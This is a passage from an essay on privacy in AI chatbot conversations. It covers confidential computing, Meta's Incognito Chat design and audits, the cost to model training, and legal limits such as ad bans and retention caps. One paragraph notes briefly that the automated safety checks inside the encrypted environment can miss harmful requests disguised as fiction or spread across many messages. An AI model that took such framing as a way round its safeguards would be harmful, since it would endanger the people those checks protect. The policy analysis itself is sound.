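Christakis leaves open who would check that the company kept to these limits. The company could declare that it did, but without outside checks, users of Sealed Mode would have only another promise to rely on. Alternatively, an independent body could certify the company against a technical standard, or a data protection authority could award a seal.

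### Computers that their owners can't see into

Confidential computing can turn some of those promises into technical limits. It processes data inside a trusted execution environment, a part of a server that the hardware isolates from the server's other software and its operators. Apple introduced a service of this kind, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024. When a request is too demanding for an iPhone, the service processes it on servers that use Apple's own chips and don't keep the data afterwards. Outside researchers can inspect the software.

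On 13 May 2026 Meta announced Incognito Chat, which applies the idea to whole conversations with its chatbot. Christakis and Swire (2026), in *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats*, call it the first real-world version of something like Sealed Mode. If Ruth used it, her phone would reach Meta's servers through a relay run by another company, Fastly. Fastly could identify her but couldn't read her message, while Meta would receive the encrypted message without learning who sent it.

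Before sending a message, her phone requests a signed statement from the server's hardware identifying the software it is running. If that software doesn't match the version Meta has publicly logged, the phone doesn't send the message. Otherwise, it encrypts the message with a temporary key shared only with the isolated environment. The software there decrypts the message, the model writes a reply, and the software encrypts the reply and clears its memory.

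If Meta can't read a conversation, it can't train on it, show it to contractors or store it for a court to demand later. Christakis and Swire infer that Meta can't use the conversation for advertising either, though this isn't in Meta's documents. These limits apply whatever boxes Ruth ticked when she opened her account. She can still report a conversation, which sends that exchange to Meta, but she has to do so each time.

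She still has to trust that AMD and Nvidia designed the chips properly, that the software Meta logged does what Meta claims, and that Meta and Fastly don't combine what they know. Researchers have repeatedly found weaknesses in this kind of hardware. One attack, called TEE.fail, taps the connection to a server's memory.

Outside auditors have tested parts of Meta's system. Trail of Bits found 28 problems, eight of them serious, including one that could have let malicious software on the server read protected memory. Meta fixed all eight before launch. NCC Group spent 115 working days reviewing an earlier WhatsApp feature that summarises messages, and confirmed that it doesn't retain data. Christakis and Swire didn't test the technology, and they don't describe it as unbreakable. But Ruth now has an assurance similar to the taxi passenger's, because someone else has tested parts of the system.

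Incognito Chat also has drawbacks for users. It handles only text and keeps nothing after the user leaves, so it is stricter than Sealed Mode and less useful for a continuing illness. Users also have to choose it. In the week of the announcement, Meta removed optional end-to-end encryption from Instagram's private messages, saying that very few people had turned it on. Some outside observers suspected pressure from police and child-safety groups instead. If Meta's explanation is right, a protected mode that users must find and switch on may leave most conversations unprotected.

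### What these limits would cost

Companies can object that their models would get worse without real conversations, which show where a chatbot misunderstands people. Christakis and Swire accept that some improvements would be slower. They expect Meta to rely on public and licensed text, conversations written by other models, and chats that users report. Meta might also use federated learning, in which phones compute small updates to a model and send those instead of the conversations.

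The size of the loss matters, and companies are best placed to measure it. They could train two versions of a model, one with users' chats and one without, and publish the difference. They already train models without most business customers' conversations, which suggests that the loss is bearable. But consumers' chats may be useful because people bring different problems to them, so the comparison isn't conclusive. The objection doesn't apply to a ban on using chats to choose ads, because advertising doesn't make the answers better.

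Safety is a more serious problem. If nobody at Meta can read Incognito Chat, nobody there can notice a user planning an attack and call the police. Meta runs automated checks inside the isolated environment that can refuse a request, suggest a helpline or temporarily block someone who keeps trying to get round the rules. But these checks can miss a harmful request disguised as fiction or spread over many messages, and no human reviewer would see it. Meta might also avoid some legal responsibility, because a victim who sues couldn't easily show that the company knew what its chatbot was saying.

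This drawback comes from making conversations unreadable, and a legal restriction doesn't have to go that far. A legislature could ban the use of conversations for training and advertising but still let trained staff read those that a classifier had flagged as dangerous. Sealed Mode makes the same compromise by giving up some secrecy to keep human review, so users must again trust the company to open conversations only for the reasons it gave.

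Another difficulty with restrictions that apply only to certain subjects is that people don't keep to one subject. Christakis's health mode would reject unrelated requests, so Ruth might describe her headaches there and her worry about the house in the ordinary chat, where the company could use it. A user who doesn't think of insomnia as a health problem might never open the protected mode.

A legislature can avoid much of this by restricting how companies use conversations, whatever the subject. A rule against choosing ads based on anything a user types requires no decision about whether insomnia is medical. It would also stop a company from advertising running shoes to someone who asked about them last week, but few people would be seriously worse off without that ad.

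A ban on training would also raise the charge of paternalism again, because it would stop Ruth even if she wanted her message to help. Her brother's interests justify some limits, but not a ban on training with chats that mention nobody else. A legislature can't claim to respect what users want if it ignores those who understood the request and said yes.

Paternalism is therefore a good objection to an absolute ban on training, and a legislature could answer it with an exception for supervised research like that done by biobanks. The objection is weaker against a retention cap or a ban on targeted ads. People who would have agreed lose little under those rules, which protect the much larger number who never made a choice. Supporters of an ad ban still have to accept that people who prefer personalised ads lose something.

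American companies could also challenge a ban in court. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the US Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the use of pharmacy records for marketing drugs to doctors. The Court objected that the law singled out marketing while allowing the same records to be used for other purposes. A ban aimed only at advertising might face the same argument, while a general minimisation rule like Maryland's would be easier to defend.

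Finally, limits on use protect users only if they are enforced. The subtitle of Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) sums up the record as "A Lot of Noise, One Fine, Zero Survivors". Weak enforcement is a reason to choose limits that outsiders can check, but not a reason to prefer consent rules, which have the same problem. A regulator can ask for a chat that should have been deleted after 30 days and see whether the company still has it. Proving that a company weighed its own interests too heavily when it decided to train on Ruth's message would be much harder.
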